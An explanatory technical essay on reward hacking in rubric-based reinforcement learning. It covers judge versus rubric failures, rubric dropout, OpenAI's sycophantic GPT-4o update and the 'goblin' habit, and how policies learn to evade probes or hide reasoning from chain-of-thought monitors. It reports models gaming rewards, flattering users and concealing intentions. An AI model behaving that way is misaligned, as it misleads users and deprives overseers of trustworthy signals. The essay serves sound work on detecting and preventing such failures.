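When a judge scores responses against a rubric, errors can come from the judge or from the rubric. Suppose a rubric for medical advice asks whether the response says when to see a doctor. If the judge accepts "seek help if needed", the error is the judge's, and a better judge would fix it. But if a response gives clear advice about seeing a doctor and also recommends a dangerous dose, a better judge won't help when the rubric has no criterion that covers doses.

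Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these failures on medical and science tasks. They compared the training judge's scores with those of a stronger panel of models from different families, and also had responses evaluated without the rubric. A developer can interpret the three measurements as follows:

| Training judge with rubric | Stronger panel with same rubric | Quality without rubric | Likely problem |
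|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | Verifier |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Rubric |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | None detected |

With weak judges, the gains did not carry over to the panel's scores. Stronger judges greatly reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Training with them made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and their overall quality fell when evaluated without the rubric.

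A likely reason is that many criteria reward a response for including something. A policy can satisfy more of them by adding material, and it loses nothing for a false or irrelevant sentence unless another criterion penalises it. The recall-only verifier in the previous section had the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but leave these to later work. They also acknowledge that the panel is made up of models, which might share errors with the judges they were checking.

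*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their scores are still comparable, but the policy can't rely on one template to satisfy the whole list. Dropping criteria can't help detect a dangerous dose if the full rubric doesn't mention doses. The study also found that hacking began late in training, and that measuring quality during the run revealed a decline that didn't show in the scores at the end.

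To test whether a monitor works, a developer needs a training run with a known flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives judges chosen biases, along with an automated system that looks for the resulting reward hacking in the policy's responses.

### Two cases at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Evaluations and small-scale user tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation specifically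 for sycophancy. The problem depended on how the rewards were combined, so auditing each one separately would not have been enough.

The second case was harmless but took longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed the increase in November 2025 but did not consider it especially alarming. It investigated again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

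ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so the words themselves may not have raised the score, but training would still make the words more common.

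OpenAI had used this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's outputs then became training data for later models, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. Developers therefore have to monitor prompts where a reward doesn't apply, and find problems before one model's outputs become another's training data.

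### Keeping part of the audit out of the reward

Once a check works, a developer may want to add it to the reward. Suppose a probe detects length in a verifier's activations, and the developer lowers the reward whenever the probe's reading is high. The policy can then get a higher reward by writing shorter answers or by finding a kind of padding that the probe doesn't detect. Before this training, a low reading was evidence that length wasn't affecting the score, but afterwards it may only mean that the policy has learned to pad its answers in ways the probe doesn't detect.

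The same applies to scores for rationales, such as the meta-verifier's ratings in DeepSeekMath-V2. Li and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions. As of September 2026, OpenAI hides a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) from graders during reinforcement learning.

Trusted labels are safer to use in training because an answer key stays correct however the policy changes. Moya et al. and Li et al. both relied on this. But if the trusted check is another learned model, the policy can learn to exploit its blind spots too, as Li et al. acknowledge.

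A developer can't fairly test a repaired verifier with the same labels used to repair it. If 100 labels are available at each check, the developer could use 70 on high-scoring outputs to update the verifier and the other 30 on a random sample of accepted outputs to test it.

Even a check that is never part of the reward loses some independence if the developer uses it to choose among checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The checkpoint that looks best will, on average, appear about 3.7 points better than it is. The developer has to label a new set of that checkpoint's outputs after choosing it to find out how good it is.
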